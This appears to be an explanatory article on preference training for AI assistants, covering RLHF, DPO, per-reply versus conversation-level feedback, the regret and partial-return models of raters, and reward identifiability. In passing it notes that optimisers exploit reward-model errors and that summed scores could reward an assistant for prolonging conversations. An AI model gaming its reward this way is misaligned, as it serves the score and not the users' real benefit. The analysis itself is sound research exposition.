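# Single-reply comparisons, conversation ratings and long-run signals in preference training

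## Background: replies, sessions and utility that builds up

Much of the behaviour of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude comes from training on recorded judgements of what people prefer. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer shows people pairs of its outputs, records which one they like better, and adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. This is called preference training. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

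In the usual comparison, a judge sees two candidate replies to the same conversation and picks the better one. A reply is one message from the assistant that answers the conversation so far, and the judge's choice is a per-reply pairwise label. The benefit to the user often takes more than one reply to appear. A student may need twenty exchanges to follow a proof, and it may not be clear until the exam whether the student learned anything. A session is one conversation from its first message to its last. Accumulated utility is what the user gains or loses over one or more sessions, whether or not it equals the sum of gains from single replies.

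### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps. First, the developer trains the model on examples of instructions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Next, judges compare outputs, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that learns to score outputs as the judges would. Finally, the assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant towards higher scores. For InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and about 31,000 for the last step.

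Labels come from several kinds of judge. In an early Anthropic interface, a paid labeller chatted with the model and chose between two possible answers. Some early projects used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the developers kept only which answer won for training. Companies also show pairs of answers to ordinary users, and other language models now do much of the judging. Lambert points out that the winning answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

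To turn wins and losses into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise. Write $h$ for the conversation so far and $y$ for a reply. Each reply has a hidden score $r(h,y)$, and the chance that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid h) = \sigma\big(r(h,y) - r(h,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

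When two replies have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to about 88%. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. Training raises that number for winning replies and lowers it for losing ones by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(h,y^{+}) - r(h,y^{-}))$, where $y^{+}$ is the winner and $y^{-}$ is the loser.

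The predicted choice between two replies depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to the score of every reply to a given history leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so these comparisons cannot show how good either reply was in absolute terms. They also cannot show whether one user's conversation is going better than another's, because each comparison is between replies to the same history.

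The formula can be used for longer stretches of behaviour as well as single replies. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning simulated environments from preferences, states it for segments of a trajectory, which are stretches of behaviour containing many actions. Segments were also the original setting. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people choose between stretches of play by programs learning Atari games. Comparisons of two short texts came later, with language models.

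The third step of RLHF needs a brake, because the reward model only approximates the judges and an optimiser will find its mistakes. Developers therefore maximise the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(h,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, which chooses the actions (in this case the assistant), $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their probabilities are. A larger $\beta$ keeps the assistant closer to the starting model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that made RLHF popular, makes a reply more likely when it did better than expected and less likely when it did worse, and it limits how far one batch of replies can move the probabilities.

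Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The best policy for the objective above has a known form, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid h)$ multiplied by $e^{r(h,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the score gives

$$r(h,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid h)} + (\text{a term that depends only on } h)$$

and the last term drops out as soon as one reply's score is subtracted from another's. The developer can put the rest straight into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the assistant on the comparisons themselves. Lambert reports that methods like PPO tend to come out slightly ahead and that DPO is much easier to run. For accumulated utility the choice between them matters less than it might seem. Both start from the same comparisons and the same assumption about choice, and neither can recover consequences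 that the judges' choices did not reflect.

### A conversation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning has terms for describing delayed consequences, and they can be applied to conversations. At turn $t$ the assistant sees a history $h_t$, which contains everything up to the user's latest message, and writes a reply $y_t$. The user responds, and the old history, the reply and the response together make up $h_{t+1}$. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) and *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on longer interactions with language models, both set up dialogue this way. The user's response is important because its content depends on what the assistant just wrote. A clarifying question may bring out a requirement the user forgot to mention, and a debugging suggestion may produce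 a new error message.

Suppose each reply brings the user some reward $r_t$, positive or negative. In the survey by Li and colleagues the quantity in this position can stand for factual correctness, teaching quality, safety, user satisfaction or success at a task. The return is the total from turn $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Adding up the rewards for each reply assumes that every benefit or harm belongs to a particular reply, though some belong only to the conversation as a whole.

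The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a technical overview of the field, Murphy (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if 17 steps away. An agent with $\gamma = 1$ counts all rewards equally, while one with $\gamma = 0$, which Murphy calls completely myopic, counts only the immediate reward. The discount factor can also be read as an assumption that the interaction has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at each step. An assistant with $\gamma = 0.9$ therefore behaves as though it had about ten replies left.

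Nobody knows the return in advance, so the theory works with expectations. The value of a history is the return to expect from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[G_t \mid h_t = h\big]$$

The Q-function is the same expectation once the next reply has been chosen:

$$Q^{\pi}(h,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[G_t \mid h_t = h,\, y_t = y\big]$$

And the advantage is the difference, or how much better this reply is than what the assistant would do on average:

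$$A^{\pi}(h,y) = Q^{\pi}(h,y) - V^{\pi}(h)$$

The superscript indicates that all these quantities depend on who writes the rest of the conversation. For example, a clarifying question is worth much more from an assistant that will use the answer than from one that will ignore it.

If the best possible policy $\pi^*$ writes the remaining replies, the value of a history equals the Q-value of the best available reply, $V^*(h) = \max_y Q^*(h,y)$. The optimal advantage $A^*(h,y) = Q^*(h,y) - V^*(h)$ is then zero for a best reply and negative for any worse one.

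In an invented example, a user asks why a program crashes but gives too little detail. The assistant can guess the cause immediately, which is worth 3 to the user now and 1 at the next turn, or ask for the error message, which is worth 0 now and 6 at the next turn. Neither choice brings any reward after that, and the next turn's reward counts as much as the current one.

| Reply | Reward now | Reward next turn | Q-value | Advantage if the assistant picks either half the time | Optimal advantage |
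|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 3 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| Ask | 0 | 6 | 6 | +1 | 0 |

Without discounting, asking is better. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, guessing is worth $3 + \gamma$ and asking is worth $6\gamma$, so guessing is better when $\gamma$ is below $0.6$. Two people could therefore agree on every reward in the table and still disagree about which reply is better, because they discount future rewards differently.

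### Why standard training treats each reply alone

In a contextual bandit, an agent sees a situation, makes a choice and receives a reward, and the choice does not affect which situation comes next. In Murphy's example of online advertising, the system picks an advertisement based on the page a visitor has open, and the visitor either clicks on it or does not. Treating this as a contextual bandit means assuming that the advertisement does not change what the visitor looks at afterwards.

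Standard RLHF has the same structure. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, the assistant writes one reply, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The next prompt comes from the dataset regardless of what the assistant wrote. Lang and colleagues describe this as the sequential problem shortened to a single step. A practical reason for shortening it is that a dataset can supply messages users have already written, but not a user's response to a new reply. Getting that response requires a person or a user simulator, which is a language model playing the user.

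Two things can make ordinary RLHF look more far-sighted than it is. The first is training data with many turns. A labeller may have a long conversation with the model, choosing a preferred reply at each turn and continuing from it. Lambert explains that developers commonly split such a conversation into separate training prompts, one for each turn. The assistant then learns to reply well to long histories, but its replies during training don't affect later turns. Li and colleagues make the same distinction in testing. In static evaluation, the transcript or the correct next turn already exists, while in interactive evaluation, the model's reply affects what it sees next. MT-Bench, a well-known test with 80 two-turn dialogues, is largely static.

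The second source of confusion is vocabulary. PPO has a value function, advantages and a discount factor $\gamma$, but in RLHF its steps are tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds its text, and the calculation ends with the last token of the reply. The discount factor is usually 1, which gives the opening words of a reply full credit for how the reply turns out, though it can be misread as giving full weight to the rest of the conversation. The user's next message counts only to the extent that a judge considered it when choosing between the replies.

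### Where feedback can enter

Developers can ask for a judgement at other points. Lang and colleagues argue for comparing two complete conversations. A seller's very high opening price may look foolish at first but can make sense as part of a plan to sell for more. (This example considers the seller's return. The buyer's would point the other way, so it matters whose utility a signal tracks.) Similarly, they argue that when an assistant lacks the information to answer well, a rater can hardly tell whether a direct answer or a question back to the user is better without seeing how the user responds and what the assistant does with the response.

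A judge can also score one conversation without comparing it to anything. Both formats are used to test finished models. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes MT-Bench as using ratings, while Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects pairwise comparisons from people who have talked with two models. Developers measure long-run signals over many sessions of one user. The most familiar is retention, the share of users who are still active after a set period.

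| Feedback | Who judges | When | What the judge has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-reply pairwise label | Labeller, user or judge model | Before the conversation goes on | The history and two candidate replies |
| Reply judged by a simulated continuation | Labeller or judge model | After a user simulator has carried the conversation on | The history, the reply and one or more invented continuations |
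| Whole-conversation comparison | Labeller, user or judge model | After both conversations have ended | Two complete conversations |
| Session rating | User, labeller or judge model | After the session | One complete conversation |
| Return visits | Nobody; the developer counts them | Days or weeks later | The user has been through earlier sessions and some of their results, but the log holds only the visits |
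| Survey answers | User | Weeks later | Many sessions, as far as the user remembers them, and some of what came of them |

Signals lower in the table are collected later, so they capture more of the consequences, but the causes are harder to identify. Labelling each reply in a ten-reply session gives a judgement of every turn, but a single rating of the session doesn't show which replies led to it. This difficulty is known as credit assignment. A later survey may also reflect other influences on the user, such as poor sleep, a new job or trying a competing product.

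Return visits have a further problem, because nobody in that row makes a judgement. People may come back to a tool because it helps them or because they can no longer do without it. Developers also infer feedback from other behaviour, such as time spent on a page, closing a tab or asking the same question again. Lambert raises the related worry that they may adopt such measures without examining how these interact with the setting they come from once a model trains on them.

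More data will not necessarily fix these problems. A million per-reply labels measure very precisely which replies judges prefer, but if the judges never considered how useful a reply would be over the following week, the labels still leave that out. The question for each signal is therefore what it could show about accumulated utility, even with unlimited data.

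## Comparing two replies: what the label assumes and reveals

### Collecting labels inside a live conversation

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed early account of how Anthropic collected per-reply labels. Crowdworkers chatted with the company's models and could ask for help with any text-based task. At each model turn, the worker saw two candidate replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. The workers made roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and another 44,000 while trying to provoke bad behaviour, in which they picked the more harmful reply.

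The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise mostly let them decide what helpfulness meant. The task didn't specify how far ahead workers should look, so one might choose the reply that reads best, and another the reply most likely to get the job done three messages later. The labels were also noisy. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Workers could mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight.

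The conversation continues from the winning reply, so the data don't show what would have followed the other one. For example, a worker who picks a direct answer over a clarifying question never learns where the question would have led. The choices also affect later histories. Helpfulness conversations gradually improve because a person removes the worse reply at every turn, while provoked conversations gradually get worse. Later labels therefore come from histories that an assistant might seldom reach without this filter.

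Anthropic trained a reward model on the choices and used its scores as rewards. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) group this project with ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They argue that the developers of all four learned a reward function and then treated each turn as a contextual bandit, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor between turns to zero. They call this decision unexplained, because rewards are usually meant to be summed over a task. An assistant trained this way gets no credit for a reply that improves later replies, unless the rater already counted that benefit when choosing.

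### Two ways to read a choice

Researchers disagree about whether raters give that credit. The usual assumption is the partial-return model, in which a rater adds up the rewards within the behaviour shown and ignores everything after it. For a single reply, the sum has one term, so the score $r(h,y)$ in the Bradley–Terry formula is just the reward for that reply.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the regret model instead. Regret is the amount by which a choice falls short of the best possible one, so it equals the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. A rater who follows this model prefers the reply with less regret:

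$$P(y \succ y' \mid h) = \sigma\big(A^*(h,y) - A^*(h,y')\big) = \sigma\big(Q^*(h,y) - Q^*(h,y')\big)$$

The second equality holds because both replies answer the same history, so $V^*(h)$ cancels. The remaining terms compare everything each reply leads to, assuming the best possible assistant writes the rest of the conversation.

They illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall and hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's partial return, but the coming crash hasn't yet lowered the first's, so the car about to crash has the higher partial return. A confident reply built on an invented source is similar, since it doesn't harm the user until they rely on it.

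In an invented example, a user asks which visa they need but doesn't mention their nationality. The assistant can answer for the most common case, which is worth 0.6 now and 0.2 later, or ask for the nationality, which is worth 0.1 now and 0.9 later. A partial-return rater compares 0.6 with 0.1 and chooses the direct answer with probability $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$. A regret rater who counts later rewards in full compares 0.8 with 1.0. The optimal advantage is −0.2 for the direct answer and 0 for the question, so this rater chooses the direct answer with probability $\sigma(-0.2) \approx 0.45$.

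The majority now favours the question, but even raters who judge consequences perfectly would pick the direct answer, the worse reply, 45 times in 100, because the logistic formula gives nearly even odds when two replies have similar rewards. If raters discounted the later reward by $\gamma$, the gap in favour of the direct answer would be $0.5 - 0.7\gamma$, so the majority would favour the question only for $\gamma$ above about 0.71.

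Suppose a developer knows only that 62% of raters chose the direct answer. Partial-return raters with the rewards above would produce this figure, and so would regret raters who think the direct answer is worth 0.5 more over the whole conversation. In either case, the developer fits the same network with the same loss and gets the same scores. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that single-step labels effectively remove the differences between models of preference. The partial-return and regret models make different predictions when raters compare longer stretches of behaviour, but most developers of language models have collected one-reply labels.

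Knox and colleagues (2022) show that under partial return, a one-step label is the same for every discount factor $\gamma$, because the first reward in a return is never discounted. The labels therefore carry no information about how much the follow-up should count, and the developer has to choose $\gamma$ some other way. Regret labels do depend on $\gamma$, because the rater discounts the future before choosing.

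### Why the top-scored reply can be the right one

A 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues argues that ignoring later turns in training is harmless if raters judge by regret. Training looks for the function $g(h,y)$ that best explains the choices through the logistic formula. The developer calls $g$ a reward, but if the choices came from optimal advantages, then $g$ approximates $A^*$. The reply with the highest optimal advantage is a best reply, so picking the reply with the highest $g$ is right at every turn. This requires no planning ahead because the rater's judgment already accounts for later turns.

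They also prove that adding up these scores over a conversation would do no damage, as long as they are exact. Suppose the highest reward available in every situation is zero, as it is when optimal advantages serve as rewards. No sequence of choices can then total more than zero, and always taking the zero-reward option reaches that total, so the value of every situation is zero. The Q-function becomes

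$$Q(h,y) = A^*(h,y) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(h,y)$$

and the discount factor drops out. In the visa example, the question scores 0 and the direct answer −0.2 whether the developer sets $\gamma$ to 0 or to 1. This offers a more charitable account of standard preference training, in which developers thought they were learning an immediate reward and got good assistants because they had learned something closer to an advantage.

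The argument depends on raters knowing how users will respond to each reply and what the best possible assistant would do next, which is a lot to expect. The Anthropic project gives some reason to doubt that they do. Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. A user would discover a dead link as soon as they clicked on it, so a rater with good foresight would have marked such replies down, and checking would have taken seconds. This is an informal observation without a count, but it concerns real dialogue, unlike most of the evidence for the regret model.

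The optimal advantage also assumes that the assistant's later replies will be the best possible, but the deployed assistant's may be worse. Suppose it makes poor use of the user's nationality, so that the clarifying question brings 0.5 later instead of 0.9. The question is then worth 0.6 in total, while the direct answer is still worth 0.8. A label based on the optimal advantage would favour the question, and so train the assistant to ask for information it can't use well. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming an assistant that picks the best reply at every turn, but real training only gets partway there.

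The learned scores will also contain errors, which matter more once a developer adds the scores up. The choices don't force the best learned score in each history to be exactly zero. In small grid-world tasks, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that picked the top score at each step with one that treated the scores as rewards and maximised their total. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 training runs. In 73 of those 75, the researchers could predict which agent did better by looking at loops, or routes that return to their starting point. If any loop had a positive total, the reward-maximising agent went round it forever. If every loop had a negative total, it headed for an exit, whether or not leaving was the better choice.

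A conversation can't return to an earlier history, but its length can vary. If the highest-scoring reply at each turn has an average learned score of +0.1 when it should be 0, twenty such replies total 2.0 and five total 0.5. This arbitrary offset would reward an assistant trained on the sum for prolonging the conversation. Training on each reply separately avoids the problem, but a developer who switches to whole conversations and keeps the old reward model can introduce it by accident.

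### What people did in a delivery game

The main human evidence for the regret model comes from a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues, who recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which they steered a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, coins earned 1, and roadblocks cost 1. The researchers presented these amounts as money. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

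They scored each model by its average prediction error on choices held back from fitting, using the same logarithmic loss that trains reward models. Regret scored 0.57 and partial return 0.62, where lower is better and a coin flip scores 0.69. These losses correspond to giving the choice a person actually made a probability of roughly 57% under regret and 54% under partial return. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well.

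Even among pairs with the same difference in reward between the two routes, people tended to prefer the route that left the van better placed for what came next, with rank correlations of at least 0.3 in the groups with enough data. This is fairly direct evidence that people consider more than the behaviour they are shown. With small sets of labels, an agent trained under the regret model reached near-optimal driving more often than one trained under the other model, but with large sets, agents trained under either model always reached it.

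Generalizing from the van game to assistants is a large step. The subjects could see the whole map, and the researchers had taught them exactly what everything was worth, whereas a rater has to guess what the user will do next and how much it matters. The game also involved no chance, so good decisions and good outcomes always went together. When chance is involved, someone judging decisions would mark down buying a lottery ticket even if it won, while someone judging outcomes would not. A rater comparing two replies chooses before the user has answered, so a lucky outcome can't yet mislead them, but they can still be wrong about what will happen next.

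A developer could also try to get people to follow a particular preference model, rather than look for the one that fits them best. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with versions of the same delivery game. In one experiment with about 40 people per group, they showed each route's partial return or regret next to it. Both displays moved choices significantly towards the matching model. This was only a proof of concept, because a real developer doesn't know the true rewards and so couldn't calculate these values.

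The more practical methods had mixed results. With ten people per group, teaching people to calculate partial return or regret brought their labels closer to the model they were taught when they labelled routes in the same game. In a new game with different rewards, the partial-return training still had an effect, but the regret training did not. The researchers suspect that the regret training had tired people out. But the untrained group's labels were already closer to regret than the labels of the group trained on partial return ever came to partial return, so regret training also had less room to change them.

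The easiest option is to reword the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes shifted choices towards partial return by a small but significant amount. Asking which path reflected better decision-making shifted choices towards regret, but this could have been chance. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers reused the decision-making question and added one about expected outcomes, asking people which path they would prefer to start with. Neither question had a significant effect in the intended direction, though the new one moved choices significantly towards regret. Each group had only nine or ten people, so the experiments could easily have missed modest effects.

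For per-reply labels, the lesson is mostly about how to word the instructions. "Pick the more helpful reply" leaves the time horizon to the rater, while "pick the reply that will leave the user better off by the end" at least states one. Raters may still be unable to follow the second instruction. The regret training did not carry over to a new game, which suggests that asking raters to calculate explicitly won't solve this.

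### When the rater's forecast is wrong

The regret model has a weakness even when raters do look ahead, because it treats their forecasts as correct. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A rater wants the robot to reach the treasure quickly and prefers a step to the left, because they wrongly believe that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. A learner that knows the real map and assumes the rater does too can only explain this choice by wrongly concluding that the rater values something on the left.

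Their alternative is bootstrapped return, which is the reward inside the stretch on show plus the rater's own estimate $V$ of what will follow:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$. $V$ doesn't have to be accurate. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together, so the false belief about the map ends up in $V$ while $r$ still describes the goal. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if a reward function can represent the rater's preferences over complete futures and the rater compares partial stretches by imagining how each would continue.

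In the visa example, suppose a rater wants exactly what the regret rater wants but has seen many assistants ignore the answers to their own questions. This rater expects the clarifying question to bring 0.5 later, compares 0.8 for the direct answer with 0.6 for the question, and picks the direct answer with probability $\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.55$. The regret model would attribute this choice to a different view of what is good for the user, even though the two raters differ only in what they expect assistants to do.

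Labels on single replies can't make use of the separation. Each reply in a conversation creates a history that no other reply could have produced. A developer can therefore move any amount from $r$ for a reply to $V$ for the histories that follow and explain every choice equally well, because the label depends only on the sum of the two. Separating goals from beliefs requires comparing stretches of conversation with different lengths, or an assumption that ties $V$ to $r$.

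Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, make a related objection to the regret model, which is that raters may have no idea what the best possible policy would do. They assume instead that raters estimate how the policy they are watching will carry on, with an error of at most $\nu$. For stretches of $L$ steps and a labelling budget of $N$ steps in total, they show that with probability $1-\delta$ the error in estimating how well the policy does is at most

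$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

More labels shrink the left-hand term. The right-hand term depends only on the length of the stretch, and it equals $\nu$ when $L = 1$. So if raters consistently misjudge where replies lead, collecting more one-reply labels won't correct the error. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and stretches of ten steps, the right-hand term falls to about $0.39\nu$, because the rater now sees most of what matters instead of having to forecast it. But the left-hand term grows by a factor of about 3.2, since the same budget covers fewer comparisons.

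In tests on a simulated running robot, Assmus and colleagues found that the best length increased with the labelling budget, as the formula predicts. Their language-model test compared sentences for toxicity and involved no user, so it doesn't show how many turns of a conversation a rater should see. Other researchers have tried showing raters a simulated continuation before they choose. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), Shani and colleagues found that training on whole-conversation comparisons beat single-turn training.

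### Scores with no fixed zero

All of this concerns what a rater had in mind. A second problem would remain even if everyone agreed on that. Take any scores $s(h,y)$ that explain the labels, and add an amount $b(h)$ that may differ from one history to the next but is the same for every reply to a given history:

$$\tilde{s}(h,y) = s(h,y) + b(h)$$

Labels depend only on the gap between two scores for the same history, so every predicted choice stays the same, and so does the training loss, however many labels there are. The total over a conversation does change, by

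$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, b(h_t)$$

and since $b$ is arbitrary, this can be any amount at all.

Suppose a student asks for help with an essay. The assistant can rewrite the essay, which leads to history A, or point out its weak argument, which leads to history B. Each history has two possible follow-up replies. The two columns below match on every label a rater could give.

| | Scores | Same scores after adding $b$ |
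|---|---|---|
| Opening reply: rewrite the essay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opening reply: point out the weak argument | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Follow-ups in history A | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.8 |
| Follow-ups in history B | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Best total through A | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Best total through B | 1.2 | 0.5 |

In both histories, and in both columns, the better follow-up wins with probability $\sigma(0.1) \approx 0.52$. But the total is higher for pointing out the weak argument in one column and for rewriting the essay in the other. If the raters judged by partial return, no number of these labels would settle which opening is better for the student over the two turns. If they judged by regret, the opening label already takes the follow-ups into account, and rewriting is the better start (0.5 against 0.3). The answer therefore depends on how the raters judged, which the labels don't record.

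A trained reward model will still give each reply in each history a definite score. The gaps between scores within one history come from the labels, but the general level for that history comes from the network's starting point, its training settings and how it generalises from similar text. When testing for gender bias, Bai and colleagues looked at differences between scores because the scores were not meaningful by themselves. They also checked whether the size of a gap matched how often workers chose the higher-scoring reply, and for models trained only on helpfulness it matched very well. That check can't detect $b(h)$ either, because it uses only gaps.

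The term $b(h)$ does not affect standard training with either PPO or DPO, because both compare replies within one history, where $b(h)$ cancels just as it does in the labels. It becomes a problem when someone sums the scores over turns or averages them to find out which conversations went well.

### What would fix the scale

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out in general how much a reward function can change without affecting the data. A reward is partially identifiable when several versions of it fit equally well, even with unlimited data. One of the paper's theorems covers labels on pairs of replies to the same history when raters follow the regret model, though the paper doesn't treat such pairs as a separate case. The theorem is about an agent that picks each action with a probability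 proportional to $e^{\beta A^*}$, where $\beta$ controls how consistently it picks the best one. It applies to these labels because the odds between any two of the agent's actions follow the same formula as a regret rater's choice between two replies.

For this agent they prove that its behaviour pins down the reward except for two kinds of change. One is moving reward between the possible next situations while keeping the average the same. The other is potential shaping, which picks a number $\Phi$ for every situation and replaces the reward with

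$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. Neither change affects which policies are best. This is the formal sense in which regret labels are good enough for choosing replies.

The labels are not enough to measure a whole session. With potential shaping, each reply's $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels against the next reply's $-\Phi(s)$, and $\Phi$ is zero once the conversation has ended. The conversation's total therefore changes by $-\Phi(h_0)$, where $h_0$ is the opening history. That amount can differ for every opening, so we can't tell from the labels whether a student who asked about an essay gained more than a programmer who asked about a bug.

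The best optimal advantage is always zero, so one way to fix the scale is to subtract the highest score in each history from every score in that history. In the essay example, the follow-up scores become 0 and −0.1 in both A and B, in both columns. Knox and colleagues tried this in 90 grid worlds and found that it removed the difference between picking the top score and maximising the total. They still advise against it in practice, because it is correct only if raters judged by regret. If they judged by partial return, history B may have offered the student more than history A, and the subtraction would erase that difference. In dialogue, it is also hard to find the highest score among all the replies an assistant could write.

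Raters could instead compare replies to different histories, which would show how $b(h)$ differs between them. A constant could still be added to every score without changing the comparisons. This constant matters only if conversations differ in their number of replies, but then it matters a lot. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid world where each step earns a reward of −1, so the agent does best by reaching the goal quickly. Adding 2 to every step makes each reward positive, and the agent then does best by never reaching the goal. Skalse and colleagues find that if raters can compare any stretches of behaviour, their comparisons completely determine the reward for everything that can actually happen. They attribute this to the flexibility of the comparisons, since raters may even compare a single step with an empty stretch in which nothing happens. For an assistant, the equivalent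 would be asking whether the user was better off with this reply than with no reply.

That result requires unlimited data and raters whose mistakes follow the logistic formula exactly. How much better one option is than another is inferred from how often raters make mistakes, so raters who never erred would reveal only the order. It is also odd to ask a person to compare a reply about an essay with a reply about a bug, and a rater might well judge instead which reply was better for its situation. The label would then reflect the advantage again, rather than the difference in level that the comparison was supposed to measure.

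Absolute ratings are the simpler option, and Bai and colleagues note that Google's LaMDA project collected them instead of comparisons. If one point on the scale means "no use to the user", it can in principle serve as a common zero for scores from different conversation histories. This works to the extent that raters use the scale the same way across topics and users. A rating of one reply also doesn't show whether the rater was thinking about the present message or about where it would lead.

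Even regret labels with a correct zero would measure only part of what matters. The return to expect from a conversation is the best that was possible at the start plus whatever the assistant's replies lost along the way:

$$V^{\pi}(h_0) = V^*(h_0) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^*(h_t,y_t)\Big]$$

Exact advantages give the second term but not the first. Suppose a tutoring session could have been worth 10 to a student, but the assistant's mistakes reduced that by 2. The student gains 8, and the advantages total −2. Another user asks for a synonym, which is worth 1, and gets a perfect answer. That session's advantages total 0, so it scores higher than the tutoring session even though it helped the user far less.

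The first term can also be negative. Someone who opens a chat at three in the morning might lose 3 compared with going to sleep, even in the best possible conversation. If the assistant makes no mistakes, its advantages total 0, as they would after a perfect tutoring session.

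## When utility is not a sum of scores for replies

Choices between replies to the same history cannot give every reply an exact score on one common scale. Even with such scores, adding them up would measure a session correctly only if the user's utility is a sum. Often a user cares about how the replies fit together, and scoring each reply by itself misses that.

### The conditions for rewards to add up

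Reinforcement learning researchers usually assume that utility is a sum of rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis: everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which preferences the hypothesis holds for.

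They start with preferences over histories (for an assistant, whole sequences of messages) and over gambles between histories. Their first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard ones for rational choice under uncertainty. Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble containing A to the same gamble with B in its place. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

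Someone who satisfies these four axioms has a utility $u$ for every complete history, and values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. In one sense that already gives us rewards that add up. We can define the reward for an exchange $t$ that follows history $h$ as the change it makes:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history with the exchange added at the end. The changes over a session sum to the session's utility by construction. But each reward now depends on everything that came before, and Bowling and colleagues point out that computing it can require a complete memory of the past.

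A reward that depends only on the exchange itself needs a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two ways a conversation could go, A and B, and put the same exchange $t$ in front of both. The difference in utility between them must stay the same, apart from a discount factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

If all five axioms hold, utility is the discounted return $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, which becomes a plain sum when $\gamma(t)$ is 1 for every exchange. The fifth axiom is the most demanding for conversations, because under it an earlier message may reduce how much the rest matters but may never reverse which continuation is better.

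*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who writes such a reward function assumes the goal satisfies all five axioms, and should check whether it does. Completeness can fail too, for instance when a user has no settled view on how to weigh honesty against comfort.

### Jokes, instructions and dinner ideas

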